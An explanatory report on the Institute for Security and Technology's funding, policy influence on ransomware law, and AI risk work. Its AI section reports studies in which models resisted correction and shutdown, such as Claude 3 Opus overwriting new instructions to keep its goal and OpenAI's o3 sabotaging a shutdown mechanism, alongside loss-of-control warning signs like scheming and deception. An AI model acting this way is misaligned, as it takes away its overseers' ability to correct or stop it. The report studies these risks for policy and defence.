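# The Institute for Security and Technology: its influence on policy and its relations with governments and AI labs

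## What IST is, who pays for it and how it produces policy advice

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is a US non-profit think tank in Oakland, California. It brings together government officials, technology companies and researchers, and its staff turn the participants' conclusions into recommendations on cybersecurity, artificial intelligence and nuclear risk. Its best-known project is the Ransomware Task Force, a coalition that in April 2021 published 48 recommendations against ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. IST cannot make anyone follow its advice, so its influence depends on what governments and companies adopt, and on how much of that they would have done anyway.

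### Origins and structure

IST began as Technology for Global Security, or Tech4GS, a small venture of national security professionals and Californian entrepreneurs. Sources disagree on when it was founded. Siviq's *Institute for Security and Technology*, an online copy of the group's tax return for 2022, gives 2015 as the year of formation and February 2016 as the start of its tax exemption. When the group changed its name in the summer of 2020, its leaders wrote in the Institute for Security and Technology's *We Are Shedding Our Startup Skin* (2020) that they had begun "four years ago". In an announcement of September 10, 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) gave 2017 as the founding year, but the legal entity must be older, because it reported $55,050 of revenue for 2016.

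In the same announcement, IST created two centres, which now run most of its work outside AI. The Center for Advancing Cybersecurity runs the Ransomware Task Force and a coalition of 13 education organisations that works on cyber defence in schools. It also runs UnDisruptable27, which tries to keep water flowing to hospitals during a cyberattack, and a newer project on AI threats to the equipment that runs physical infrastructure. The Perry-Shultz Center for Technology & Strategic Stability is named after William Perry, a former US secretary of defense, and George Shultz, a former US secretary of state. Its staff study the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that link nuclear weapons to the people authorised to use them. They also promote CATALINK, a design for a secure line between the leaders of nuclear-armed states in a crisis.

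AI remains a third portfolio alongside the centres. It covers working groups on AI risk, export controls on AI chips, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. IST named a president for each centre in September 2026 but none for the AI work.

### Where the senior staff come from

Philip Reiner, the chief executive and a co-founder, was senior director for South Asia on the National Security Council staff in President Obama's White House. Before that he was a civil servant in the Pentagon's policy office, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Philip Reiner*. ORF's *Philip Reiner*, a profile on an Indian think tank's website, adds two other White House posts, on Pakistan and Afghanistan. SICW's *Speaker*, a biography from a Singapore government conference, also lists work at the defence contractor Raytheon.

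Steve Kelly, president of the Perry-Shultz Center, served on the National Security Council and in the FBI. Nicholas Leiserson, who heads the cybersecurity centre, was assistant national cyber director for cyber policy and programs in the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. He also worked for Congressman Jim Langevin. Megan Stifel became chief operating officer in 2026 after several years as chief strategy officer. She has also directed the Ransomware Task Force and testified on ransomware before a House subcommittee in April 2024.

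### Money

IST's revenue grew about fourteenfold between 2020 and 2025. The figures below for years up to 2024 come from the tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Institute For Security And Technology*. The 2025 figures come from IST's *2025 Annual Report*, which it published before its auditors had finished.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $691,948 | $538,617 |
| 2021 | $1,457,910 | $969,109 |
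| 2022 | $4,408,210 | $2,667,709 |
| 2023 | $4,788,129 | $2,449,158 |
| 2024 | $3,587,978 | $4,436,894 |
| 2025 | $9,681,574 | $5,684,776 |

In 2022 IST forwarded $657,738, a quarter of its spending that year, to the Ukraine Defense Fund, an Ohio charity for which it acted as fiscal sponsor. IST's *2024 Annual Report* lists revenue of $3,702,639, which is $114,661 more than the tax return for that year. They differ because the annual report includes $128,530 of donated services and the two documents count investment gains differently.

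Grants from non-government donors made up $9,279,924 (96%) of IST's 2025 revenue. Foreign governments gave $201,263, and IST reported no US government grants. The surplus of nearly $4 million probably overstates IST's financial health, because charities often have to record a grant before the year in which they spend it. IST noted, for example, that its 2023 accounts included $1 million meant for 2024 programmes.

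IST's 2025 donors include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Future of Life Institute, Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge, which all fund or campaign for work on catastrophic risks, including those from AI. Corporate donors include Meta, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Mastercard, Banco Santander, the security firm Zscaler and the cyber insurer Coalition. The list also includes older philanthropic supporters, such as Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the Hewlett Foundation, and the German and Swiss foreign ministries. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears by name. But IST also thanks "a number of donors who chose to remain anonymous" and gives no amounts for any donor, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the $9.3 million came from AI companies or from funders worried about AI.

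Grantable's *Institute for Security and Technology*, which compiles grants from tax filings, lists grants to IST between 2020 and 2024 of $3.7 million from the Craig Newmark Foundation, about $2.8 million from Hewlett and $1.5 million from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Together they make up roughly half of IST's income over those five years.

It is harder to establish whether US government money reached IST before 2025. The 2022 tax return lists $304,550 in government grants without identifying the government. For 2024, IST's accounts show $691,011 of "grants and contracts" with no breakdown, and Impala's *INSTITUTE FOR SECURITY AND TECHNOLOGY*, a partly machine-written charity profile, puts government grants above 15% of revenue. Foreign ministries could account for all of this, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) lists Germany, Switzerland and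 Spain among IST's supporters, but the figures don't rule out a federal grant.

### The question of independence

IST advises governments on how to treat industries that help pay for it. Meta and Microsoft build AI models, AWS rents out computing power that others use to build theirs, and all three have a stake in AI and cybersecurity rules. In April 2025, IST published a report revisiting the regulations against bundling as a way to get more small businesses to buy cyber insurance. Coalition, which sells cyber insurance, donated to IST that year. Nothing on record suggests that Coalition shaped the report, and the argument may well be sound, but readers of the recommendations would want to know about the donation.

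Money from AI-safety funders raises a different concern. These donors have no product to protect, but they have a view about which dangers matter most, and their funding can determine which projects exist. Coefficient Giving supported IST's task force on Security Level 5, the strictest of five levels of protection that the research organisation RAND has defined for AI models. A sceptic who thinks that loss of control over AI is a distraction from present harms could reasonably ask whether IST would have put so much effort into this work without such backers. Against this, corporate and safety funders have different interests on some questions, which makes IST less dependent on either. The extent of that independence depends on how much each group gives, and IST does not publish those amounts.

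IST answers all this mostly with a statement of values. Its *About* page promises "integrity over self-interest" and high standards of transparency, but gives no rule on whether donors may see drafts or when IST must refuse a gift. In the September 2026 announcement, IST went further, claiming that its approach lets it "avoid government or industry biases". Its tax return for 2022 records a conflict-of-interest policy, yearly disclosures by the people it covers, and no lobbying. Charity Navigator's *Institute for Security and Technology* gives full marks for having an audit committee and making no loans to officers. These safeguards mainly prevent insiders from enriching themselves and do little about the subtler problem of a donor's priorities becoming the think tank's own.

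### How IST arrives at a recommendation

In 2019 IST asked its partners in industry, government and civil society what they needed from it. They wanted trusted places to talk, experts from beyond the usual circle, and someone to see ideas through to implementation. Reiner (2024), in *Delivering results requires a critical action think tank*, described an approach that still closely matches those answers.

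IST's staff begin a project by choosing a problem, sometimes in response to events. In April 2025 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program, the shared catalogue of known software flaws, came within days of shutting down over a US government contract. IST began work on a reform plan for the program and published the plan that October. In other projects, experts define the problem. For a 2024 study of how generative AI affects social cohesion, IST gathered 26 specialists, including a paediatrician and several bioethicists, who settled on four questions. A good choice of problem gives IST a question narrow enough to answer. One weakness of this process is that projects also need funding, so IST will probably not study a problem that interests no donor.

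The next step is a working group of invited experts who meet repeatedly. The groups on AI in nuclear command include a former head of US Strategic Command, a former deputy secretary general of NATO and the chief executives of technology companies. Members give IST knowledge it could not find in published sources, and may later take the ideas back to their own institutions. The choice of members also determines which objections anyone hears. A group in which the affected companies are well represented may come to favour measures those companies find acceptable. Outsiders can seldom check whether this has happened, because IST holds some meetings under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it.

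IST tests its ideas in workshops and crisis exercises. In July 2025 it took leaders of AI labs, former senior officials and civil society figures through a simulated crisis in the Rocky Mountains, which Reiner openly says went badly. The industry participants waited for the government side to use powerful AI tools decisively. The former officials replied that industry had the expertise and that they neither knew nor trusted the tools. Reiner also reports that a leader from a frontier AI lab later said the event had "a profound influence on the direction of our research", but names neither the person nor the lab. One exercise with invited participants is also weak evidence of how a real government would behave.

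The staff then write up recommendations, preferably addressed to a specific body. In its project on US–China industrial competition, IST said that nobody has an overview of the quantum technology sector, proposed a map of technologies and supply chains, and named the Department of Commerce as the office that could produce it. A text like this gives officials something to act on and everyone else a dated document to compare with later policy. The number of recommendations is a poor guide to their worth. IST counted 95 in 2024 and counts another 97 for 2025 on its website, and among that many, a few are bound to resemble something a government does.

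IST staff take their recommendations to people who can use them by testifying in Congress, briefing diplomats and officials privately, and filing public comments, which are written submissions that anyone may send to an agency that has asked for views. The private briefings may matter most and leave the least public record. Public comments are easy to find, but an agency receives many of them and doesn't have to give IST's any particular weight.

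Finally, IST tracks what governments have adopted, most thoroughly for the ransomware proposals. The results depend heavily on how progress is rated. IST reported in 2024 that 92% of the 48 recommendations had seen "some or significant progress", but in the same annual report it described an event about the 24 that had seen "little to no progress". Both descriptions can fit the same list only if "some" progress can also be very little. This tracking is IST's own assessment of its work, and it can show where a proposal has stalled but not whether IST caused any progress.

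### Three grades of evidence

Attributing a policy to IST requires evidence that the policy came about because of IST, beyond its resemblance to an IST recommendation. The relevant evidence has three grades, which from weakest to strongest are a claim, a match and a credit.

The grade "claim" covers IST's own statements that it had an effect. These need careful reading, since one about Anthropic became stronger from one annual report to the next. In its report for 2024, IST cited an unnamed Anthropic representative as saying that the company's public tracker of its voluntary commitments was "partially inspired" by IST's work. The report for 2025 described the tracker as "inspired by IST's work". Both versions count as claims because IST itself relays the credit.

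A match is a case where a government or company does something that IST had already recommended in public, in terms specific enough to recognise. In November 2022 IST and its partners published a framework for reporting cyber incidents, followed in March 2023 by an edition on aligning the rules internationally. A year later the US Department of Homeland Security and the European Commission announced that they would compare their reporting rules and try to align them. The timing is consistent with IST's influence, but any company that must report one attack to several regulators would have asked for the same thing. IST's staff and working groups also include former officials, so a recommendation may repeat what an agency was already planning, in which case the idea came from the government.

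A credit is a statement by the government or company, in its own document or on the record, that IST's work contributed. It is the strongest of the three but isn't proof, because officials thank people out of courtesy and rarely explain what they would have done otherwise. It counts for less when it comes from a member of the working group or from a company that gives IST money.

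## How IST's cybersecurity proposals reached Congress, the White House, the State Department and CISA

The best evidence that IST has changed government policy comes from the Ransomware Task Force. IST set it up in December 2020, after a year in which ransomware gangs hit nearly 2,400 US governments, schools and healthcare facilities. More than 60 experts volunteered for three months of intensive work. The co-chairs were Philip Reiner of IST, Kemba Walden of Microsoft, John Davis of Palo Alto Networks, Jen Ellis of the security firm Rapid7, Michael Phillips of the cyber insurer Resilience, and three people from non-profits: Megan Stifel, then at the Global Cyber Alliance, Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance and Chris Painter of the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise. The US, British and Canadian governments also took part, so some of the governments IST hoped to persuade had helped shape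 the advice.

IST published the results as *Combating Ransomware* on April 29, 2021, and Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas joined the launch. His presence shows that IST had access to the department's leadership, though it had already begun its own "sprint" against ransomware in March.

The 48 recommendations cover deterring attackers, disrupting their business, preparing potential victims and responding to attacks. Each comes with a deadline and a body to take the lead, which makes later comparison possible. IST gave priority to five groups of measures:

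- diplomatic and police pressure on countries that shelter ransomware gangs
- a White House-led campaign, run through new coordinating bodies
- recovery funds for victims, compulsory reporting of ransom payments and a duty to consider alternatives before paying
- a common framework to help organisations prepare
- closer regulation of cryptocurrency businesses

Members could not agree whether governments should ban ransom payments, so the report contains no recommendation on a ban. IST predicted that attacks could fall within a year if governments and companies carried out the whole framework.

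### The Joint Ransomware Task Force, from proposal to operation

One recommendation, Action 1.2.2, was to create a Joint Ransomware Task Force inside the US government. A White House working group would oversee the task force, which would mainly choose targets for disruption and decide which agency did what. Security vendors, telecoms companies and others would work with the task force through a separate private-sector "hub".

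Senators Gary Peters and Rob Portman introduced a bill on reporting cyber incidents on September 28, 2021. Eight days later, their committee approved a version that required the National Cyber Director, a White House official, to create a Joint Ransomware Task Force. Congress then included legislation derived from the senators' proposal in a large spending act, which President Biden signed on March 15, 2022, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's summary, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act Signed Into Law*. The final text made the director of CISA responsible for creating the task force.

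The statute's wording is the strongest sign of IST's influence. IST had proposed a body to coordinate "an ongoing, nationwide campaign against ransomware" and to "identify and pursue opportunities for international cooperation". The statute, reproduced in GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, gives the body the same name and uses almost exactly the same words. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Either the bill's drafters borrowed from IST's report or both texts drew on an older source, perhaps supplied by an official who sat on IST's task force.

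The committee's own account gives IST less credit. *Cyber Incident Reporting Act of 2021* (2022), the report on the bill by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, quotes the Ransomware Task Force in support of making victims disclose ransom payments, one of IST's priority proposals. The proposal was contested, and an amendment to narrow the payment rule failed on a 7–7 vote. But the report doesn't mention IST where it explains the joint task force.

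Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, came closer to giving credit for that idea. She announced the new body at IST's anniversary celebration on May 20, 2022, and spoke of companies plugging "into the hub as envisioned in the Ransomware Task Force Report", as quoted in Security Boulevard's *CISA Announces Joint Ransomware Task Force* (2022). Some courtesy was to be expected from a guest, and the remark concerns the private-sector hub more than the government body, but it did tie her plans to a specific part of IST's report.

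Congress created a weaker task force than IST wanted. IST had asked for one able to use "all tools of national power", but the law limits it to the powers its member agencies already have. CISA and the FBI co-chaired the first meeting in September 2022. At the second, in December, members reviewed the efforts of several working groups, including one on standardising how federal agencies deal with victims, according to CISA's *Readout of Second Joint Ransomware Task Force Meeting* (2022). In May 2023 CISA (2023) announced an updated guide to preventing and recovering from attacks, which the agencies had developed through the task force. CISA also relies on the task force for tips, which it uses to warn organisations before an intruder locks their data. This work is useful, but IST had wanted the task force mainly to direct disruption of the gangs, and guides and meeting summaries show little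 about how well it does that.

### The recovery fund

IST's claim to credit for the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund is much weaker. The 2021 report called for funds to help victims restore their systems, so that cost would be less of a reason to pay a ransom. Later that year, Congress authorised a federal fund with almost the same name. Stifel (2026) told Congress in *The Ransomware Task Force Report at Five Years* that it did so "in response to RTF recommendations".

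Her account doesn't fit the dates, because Peters and Portman introduced their bill for the fund, the U.S. Senate's *S. 1316* (2021), on April 22, 2021, a week before IST published. Nextgov's *Senators Introduce Fresh Slate of Cybersecurity-Centered Bills* (2021) traced the provisions to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body of lawmakers, officials and industry figures that Congress had created to rethink cyber policy, and noted that Biden's first budget request already included the fund. In 2021, IST credited the commission with the related idea of letting the government declare a "cyber disaster". IST did not originate the bill, though it may have helped it advance once it was before Congress.

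The fund also serves a different purpose from the one IST described. Its money can be used only when the homeland security secretary declares a significant incident, and the sponsors proposed $20 million over seven years. Baltimore alone spent $18.2 million recovering from its 2019 ransomware attack. A fund of that size can help in a national emergency, but it will not change many victims' decisions about whether to pay a ransom. The fund may not keep even this money. In January 2026 the House passed a spending bill that would have moved all of it into CISA's ordinary budget.

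### What else was driving the government

Eight days after IST published its report, a gang attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol and jet fuel to the eastern and southern United States. The company shut its pipelines for six days, fuel ran short across the Southeast and Biden addressed the nation. Attacks on Ireland's health service and on JBS, the world's largest meat processor, followed within the month. Any government would have acted after these attacks. They, rather than IST's report, are the obvious cause of the response at the G7 summit in June, Biden's warning to President Putin the same month and new security rules for pipelines.

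Some of the policy was already under way before IST's report. The Justice Department had set up its own ransomware task force in early April 2021. IST acknowledged this in Action 1.2.4, where it asked senior officials to maintain the priority they had just given ransomware cases. IST later counted that recommendation as a success, although part of that success predated the report. The Solarium Commission had identified the gap in incident reporting in March 2020, and the Senate committee quoted the commission before it quoted IST.

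IST's most likely contribution was to the form of the response. The Colonial Pipeline attack gave politicians a reason to legislate quickly, and IST's report had just given them a list of measures, written with help from several large companies, that suggested who should carry out each one. Without the report, Congress would probably still have passed a law on incident reporting and the White House would still have gathered its allies, but a statutory body with this name and mandate seems less likely.

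### Five years of scorecards

IST staff score the recommendations themselves, using public information. The first scorecard appeared in IST's *The Ransomware Task Force* (2022) and the next two in *Gaining Ground* (2023) and *Doubling Down* (2024). The latest is Stifel's five-year review.

| Scorecard | Significant action | Preliminary action | No known action |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 12 | 29 | 7 |
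| May 2023 | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| April 2024 | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| April 2026 | 24 | 20 | 4 |

IST's figure of 92% combines significant and preliminary action, and only half of the recommendations had seen significant action by 2023. IST counts new laws and policies as significant action, even if the recommendation has not been fully carried out. Part of the increase between 2022 and 2023 may come from a change of method, because in 2023 IST began to assess recommendations whose results are hard to measure, such as running a "sustained, aggressive" campaign. IST admitted that it may never learn whether governments are using some of the mechanisms it proposed.

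The totals have not changed since 2023, but by April 2026 IST had upgraded two recommendations and downgraded two, the first reversals it had recorded. One of the upgraded recommendations concerned an insurance industry consortium for pooling data on losses. The other concerned "target decks", which IST described in 2024 as ranked lists of the worst gang members, arranged like playing cards to draw attention to them. IST upgraded this recommendation because police takedowns had become broader and better coordinated, which is welcome but is not what IST had recommended.

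IST downgraded a grant programme for state and local cybersecurity, which had lost its funding, and a network for sharing incident reports. Stifel described the network as "defunct", but IST still gave it a "preliminary action" score because of the US–EU agreement on reporting rules. A stricter marker could easily have moved both down a grade, and no outside body checks the scores.

Governments have acted least on IST's proposals to limit ransom payments. Three of the four recommendations with no known action concern what victims must do before they pay, such as weighing the costs and benefits. The Senate committee's 2021 bill would have required a "due diligence review" before any payment. The law as passed requires critical infrastructure companies to report a payment within 24 hours of making it, whereas IST wanted payments reported to governments beforehand. Even this weaker requirement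 had not taken effect by April 2026, more than four years after Biden signed the law, because CISA had not issued the final rule.

Howard Solomon's *The Ransomware Task Force report five years later* (2026) reports that "progress has slowed", which was the task force's own conclusion. It also describes a continuing disagreement over banning ransom payments. Stifel feared that a ban could start "a game of chicken" with the gangs, with some victims paying in secret, and Michael Daniel saw no sense in a ban until most organisations meet minimum security standards.

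### Whether ransomware fell

Attacks can increase even if a government adopts every recommendation on the list. The security firm CrowdStrike recorded 1,474 attacks in 2020 and 2,686 in 2021, the year IST published its recommendations. In 2022 police and insurers saw reports slow or even fall. Attacks on US targets also dipped in the first half of that year, which IST attributed partly to Russia's invasion of Ukraine distracting many of the gangs. But ransom payments passed $1 billion for the first time in 2023, and IST wrote the following spring that the rate of attacks "is not diminishing and may be growing". According to Solomon's figures, reported incidents rose from about 3,000 in 2022 to 8,000 in 2025.

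IST now cites the reduced severity of attacks as evidence of its success. Stifel argues that ransomware poses less of a threat to national security than in 2021, because criminals increasingly steal data without locking it. A hospital whose files have leaked can still treat patients. Google's Mandiant unit found encryption in 31% of its cases in 2025, down from 39% a year earlier, and fewer than 30% of US victims now pay. Stifel credits members of the task force with a "significant impact" on this shift.

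She may be right, but the figures can't show it. Better backups and detection software make encrypting victims' files less profitable whatever Congress does, and police forces were already dismantling criminal networks before IST's report. The data are also poor. Victims reported $32 million of ransomware losses to the FBI for 2025, while one cryptocurrency tracking firm estimated worldwide payments at just under $1 billion. The stalled reporting rule would help fill that gap, so the delay also makes it harder to find out whether the other measures worked.

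### Testimony in Congress

IST staff have also testified before Congress. In 2024, Steve Kelly testified on Chinese cyber threats and Stifel on ransomware.

Stifel testified again on April 21, 2026, at a joint hearing of the House Homeland Security subcommittees on border security and cybersecurity. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Online Scams, Crypto Fraud, and Digital Extortion* (2026) lists her alongside witnesses from the security firm Halcyon, the cryptocurrency tracing firm TRM Labs and the trade body USTelecom. The five-year progress chart comes from this hearing, since IST states on it that the text is an excerpt from her testimony.

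*Testimony of Megan Stifel "Online Scams, Crypto Fraud, and Digital Extortion"* (2026) mainly called for a long-term or permanent renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which authorizes sharing information about threats. Stifel also asked for more help for state and local governments and for continued oversight of CISA, which had reportedly lost a third of its workforce. She went beyond the 2021 report in asking lawmakers to look at residential proxy networks, which route criminals' traffic through ordinary people's home devices, and at registrars, the companies that register domain names. In one sample, 20 of about 3,000 registrars accounted for 84% of malicious domains.

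The cuts have changed IST's relationship with CISA. In 2022 the agency's director announced a new government body at an IST event. By 2026 IST was asking Congress to protect the agency's capacity, and much of the unfinished work on the scorecard depends on that capacity. CISA has since planned more than 300 new hires, which Stifel took as proof that the original cuts went too deep.

### The diplomatic route

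In 2021 IST called for an international coalition against ransomware to be formed within three to six months. That October the White House brought together 30 governments to launch the Counter Ransomware Initiative, which now has more than 76 member states and organisations. CyberScoop reported in 2023 that the initiative had met IST's recommendation. Stifel more cautiously calls it "aligned with" the recommendation, which is about right because the G7 had already promised joint action in June 2021, after the Colonial Pipeline attack. IST makes a stronger claim about the recovery fund, though the evidence for it is weaker.

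IST has since become a founding member of the initiative's Private Sector Advisory Panel, which helps guide the work of the member governments. The initiative met at the White House in 2024 and in Singapore in 2025. A seat on the panel is good evidence that governments value IST's advice, but it doesn't show which decisions IST has affected. In November 2023, the initiative's members endorsed a statement that their own governments should not pay ransoms, though most have not gone that far for companies.

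IST is also taking its method abroad. Brazil has completed a ransomware task force on the same model, and as of April 2026 IST was working with Mexico's government to set one up. These projects may be better evidence of IST's influence than the scorecards, since a foreign government that copies the process has chosen IST's approach specifically.

IST's link to the State Department is looser. IST proposed the department as a lead for joint declarations against ransomware and for a worldwide network of investigators. In July 2021 the department offered up to $10 million for tips connecting cybercriminals to foreign states, and it later joined Australia, India and Japan in a statement on ransomware. Both steps fit IST's advice, but the department had ample reason to take them anyway. The administration has since dissolved large parts of the department's cyber bureau and cut programmes that help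 other countries improve their defences. Stifel warned that this would delay action against countries that tolerate ransomware gangs.

### Software flaws and school networks

Two later campaigns concern systems that many organisations share. The first is IST's October 2025 plan to reform the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, the catalogue of software flaws. Defenders everywhere use its numbering to confirm they are discussing the same flaw, so a lapse in the programme would affect far more than the US government. Six months later, Stifel told Congress that the programme still needed "a firm foundation".

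The second is an effort to fund school cybersecurity through E-Rate, the federal programme that subsidises internet access for schools and libraries. In 2021, IST similarly advised governments to direct existing grants towards ransomware defence before creating new ones. IST's education coalition gives it allies among state school officials and the district staff who run school networks. The need has grown since the state and local grant programme lost its funding and the government cancelled subsidised security services for states and localities. Those losses also show that a later Congress or administration can stop funding a programme that advocates have won.

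## How IST works with AI developers and takes the results to governments

IST's ransomware proposals needed action from Congress and federal agencies. Its work on AI also depends on the companies that build the models, because they know the technology best and can change their practices without waiting for a law. IST works with them mainly through its AI Risk Reduction Initiative, which develops technical and policy measures against the risks of advanced models with money from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, according to IST's *AI Risk Reduction Initiative*. The initiative grew out of a 2023 project on whether developers should let anyone download their models.

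### From open models to loss of control

*How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) replaced the usual choice between "open" and "closed" models with seven levels of access. At the lowest level, the developer shares nothing. The other levels, in increasing order of access, are a published paper, two kinds of API (a connection for sending requests to a model on the developer's servers), downloads for approved users, downloads for anyone, and full openness. A model released at one of the middle levels can end up at another. In February 2023, Meta began granting researchers access to its LLaMA model case by case, and a week later someone leaked it online.

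Brammer then rated six risks at each level of access. Four grew with access: malicious use, failure to comply with rules, removal of humans from decisions, and "capability overhang", meaning abilities the developer did not foresee. A race to cut corners on safety became more likely at the highest levels, assuming the winner takes the whole market. The risk of reinforcing bias rose and fell across the levels. Nihill pointed out in *Open access to AI foundational models poses various security and compliance risks* that developers cannot take back a fully open model after releasing it.

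The direction of these findings is unsurprising, because more people can misuse a model when more people have it. The ratings for the intermediate levels are more useful, but Brammer acknowledged that they rest partly on the working group's judgement. She described the benefits of openness but did not rate them in the same way, so a government could not use the matrix alone to decide whether openness is worth the risk.

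AI labs took part as interviewees, survey respondents and members of closed-door meetings. The labs cannot be identified, because IST named 15 contributors and reviewers without their employers and thanked others who could not be named. IST's launch announcement, *IST, industry and civil society contributors release report assessing risks* (2023), quotes the contributor Chloe Autio praising the matrix for its nuance, and notes that she was also an IST adviser. The conclusions did not suit every company with an interest in the subject. Meta, the best-known advocate of open models at the time, appears among IST's donors for 2024 and 2025.

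IST next addressed two of the six risks, malicious use and compliance failure. *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction* (Kangeter, 2024) proposed measures against malicious use for each stage of a model's life, such as checking training data, hiring people to attack the model before release and limiting how many requests a user can send. For compliance failure, IST studied what had gone wrong in industries close to AI and proposed remedies in March 2025. Many of these measures were already common at leading labs, so a lab that uses them has not necessarily taken IST's advice.

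In 2025 the initiative's working groups brought together more than 30 people from AI labs, government agencies and research institutions. That April, members told IST that policymakers knew little about loss of control, a hypothetical state in which an AI system goes beyond its limits and its operators can no longer stop it or undo the results. In response, *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) uses a method from the intelligence agencies called indications and warning, in which analysts list the signs that would precede a threat and then watch for them. The paper's seven signs are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a goal the developers did not intend, and gradual drift in behaviour. A six-step scale converts sightings of these signs into a warning level.

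| Level | What puts the world there |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs in research, testing or use |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same sign |
| 3 | Similar incidents across different uses, or two signs together in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three signs in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm |
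| 5 | Controls fail and large-scale harm follows |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues declined to say which level applied in early 2026, though that is what a policymaker would most want to know. Their evidence shows why it would have been hard to decide. In one experiment they cite, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overwrote its new instructions to preserve its existing goal, which they class as both scheming and self-preservation. This happened in a test, which suggests Level 1, but the presence of two signs in one system suggests Level 3.

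The evidence also varies in relevance. Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials, which bears directly on control. IST also counts as evidence a study that found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 files of AI-written code. Those flaws matter, but human programmers write insecure code too, so the flaws alone don't show a loss of control.

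IST lists 12 outside contributors to this report, again without naming their employers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists one of them, Mary Phuong, under Google DeepMind. The contributors gave feedback and attended meetings, which does not commit their employers to its conclusions. Google DeepMind had changed its safety framework in September 2025 to cover models that resist being redirected or shut down. That month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that defined a "loss-of-control scenario" and would involve the Department of Energy in assessing the risk. IST published five months later, so the report can't have prompted either step, though IST staff were already discussing the subject with labs and officials.

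### Anthropic's Transparency Hub

IST's best-known claim about an AI company concerns the web page where Anthropic tracks its voluntary commitments, which is now part of Anthropic's Transparency Hub. When the page appeared in November 2024, *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* (Swift, 2024) counted 72 commitments made over 16 months. Anthropic's policy chief thought the page might be the start of an industry standard.

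IST's source, an unnamed Anthropic representative, said IST's work on compliance was only part of the inspiration. Reiner left out that qualification in the opening letter of the 2024 annual report, and IST left it out again in the 2025 report. The 2025 report also lists the tracker among that year's results, so IST has counted one event from November 2024 in two successive years.

Anthropic does not name IST in either version of the page. The earlier version, Anthropic (2024), is dated November 19, 2024, but the company must have edited it later, because it mentions an economic index that Anthropic launched in February 2025. In the current version, updated on July 23, 2026, Anthropic names many more partners but still not IST. Elsewhere on the page it does credit small non-profits, explaining, for example, that it used advice from the child-safety group Thorn to improve its filters. Those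 credits are for work on particular safeguards, so IST's absence doesn't disprove the claim, but IST is the only source for it.

The company says it made the page because it had signed up to several voluntary frameworks and found that they overlapped. The earlier version lists eight, including a G7 code of conduct and commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. That gave the company good reason to put everything on one page without anyone suggesting it. IST's main proposals on compliance also came out four months after the tracker, so any influence IST had must have come from earlier work or private conversations.

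One later change does resemble IST's advice. In 2024 IST recommended legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers. Anthropic's earlier page doesn't mention whistleblowing, while the 2026 version describes an anonymous reporting channel and a policy against retaliation. Many other people had been asking AI companies for the same thing, and Anthropic doesn't credit IST for this change either. At most, the evidence supports that someone at Anthropic told IST its work had been one of several influences on the tracker.

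### A security standard for the strongest models

The Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force gives labs something more specific to adopt. Security Level 5 is the highest of five levels that RAND set out in 2024 for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model. Level 1 should stop amateur hackers, and Level 5 should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND concluded that no organisation could reach Level 5 with existing tools and practices.

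IST set up the task force, with funding from Coefficient Giving, to work out what reaching that level would involve. More than 100 people took part, including security engineers from frontier AI labs, government security specialists and data centre providers, with executives and engineers on separate tracks. By the end of 2025 the task force had finished a first draft, version 0.1, with 43 controls in 10 families. The draft adapts a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and covers networks, buildings, machines, staff and supply chains. The task force also proposed clearance levels for lab employees, similar to those governments use for access to secrets.

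The draft covers only investments that take years to complete. It is meant to keep SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, so a lab that carried out all 43 controls would still need to do more to reach that level. Starting with these investments is sensible because a company cannot easily redesign a finished data centre or replace its chip suppliers. But companies would have to spend heavily now against a threat that may not materialise for years, and a lab that does so alone may fall behind its competitors. IST argues that the same measures would help contain AI systems that act on their own, which gives labs worried about loss of control a second reason to pay for them.

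IST's account of 2025 does not name any lab that has adopted the standard. Reiner reports that one lab's security chief encouraged IST to keep pushing for higher standards, but he does not name the person or the company. Anthropic's July 2026 page describes two-party controls on access to its models, an international certification for managing AI and work with two industry security groups, but does not mention SL5. Companies have reasons to keep security plans private, so the omission is only weak evidence that Anthropic ignores the standard.

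The task force now has its own website, where it publishes the standard along with free tools, and IST still lists it among its projects. IST says it "incubated" the group, which suggests it expected the task force to become more independent.

### Rehearsing a crisis

On April 8, 2025, IST ran a crisis exercise alongside a technology symposium at Johns Hopkins University in Washington. Participants represented bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the scenario, which began with ambiguous intelligence that a frontier lab might have lost control of a model. The organisers then added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible Chinese breakthrough to human-level general AI. Teams had to decide whether to believe the intelligence, how to contain the danger and what response would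 be proportionate.

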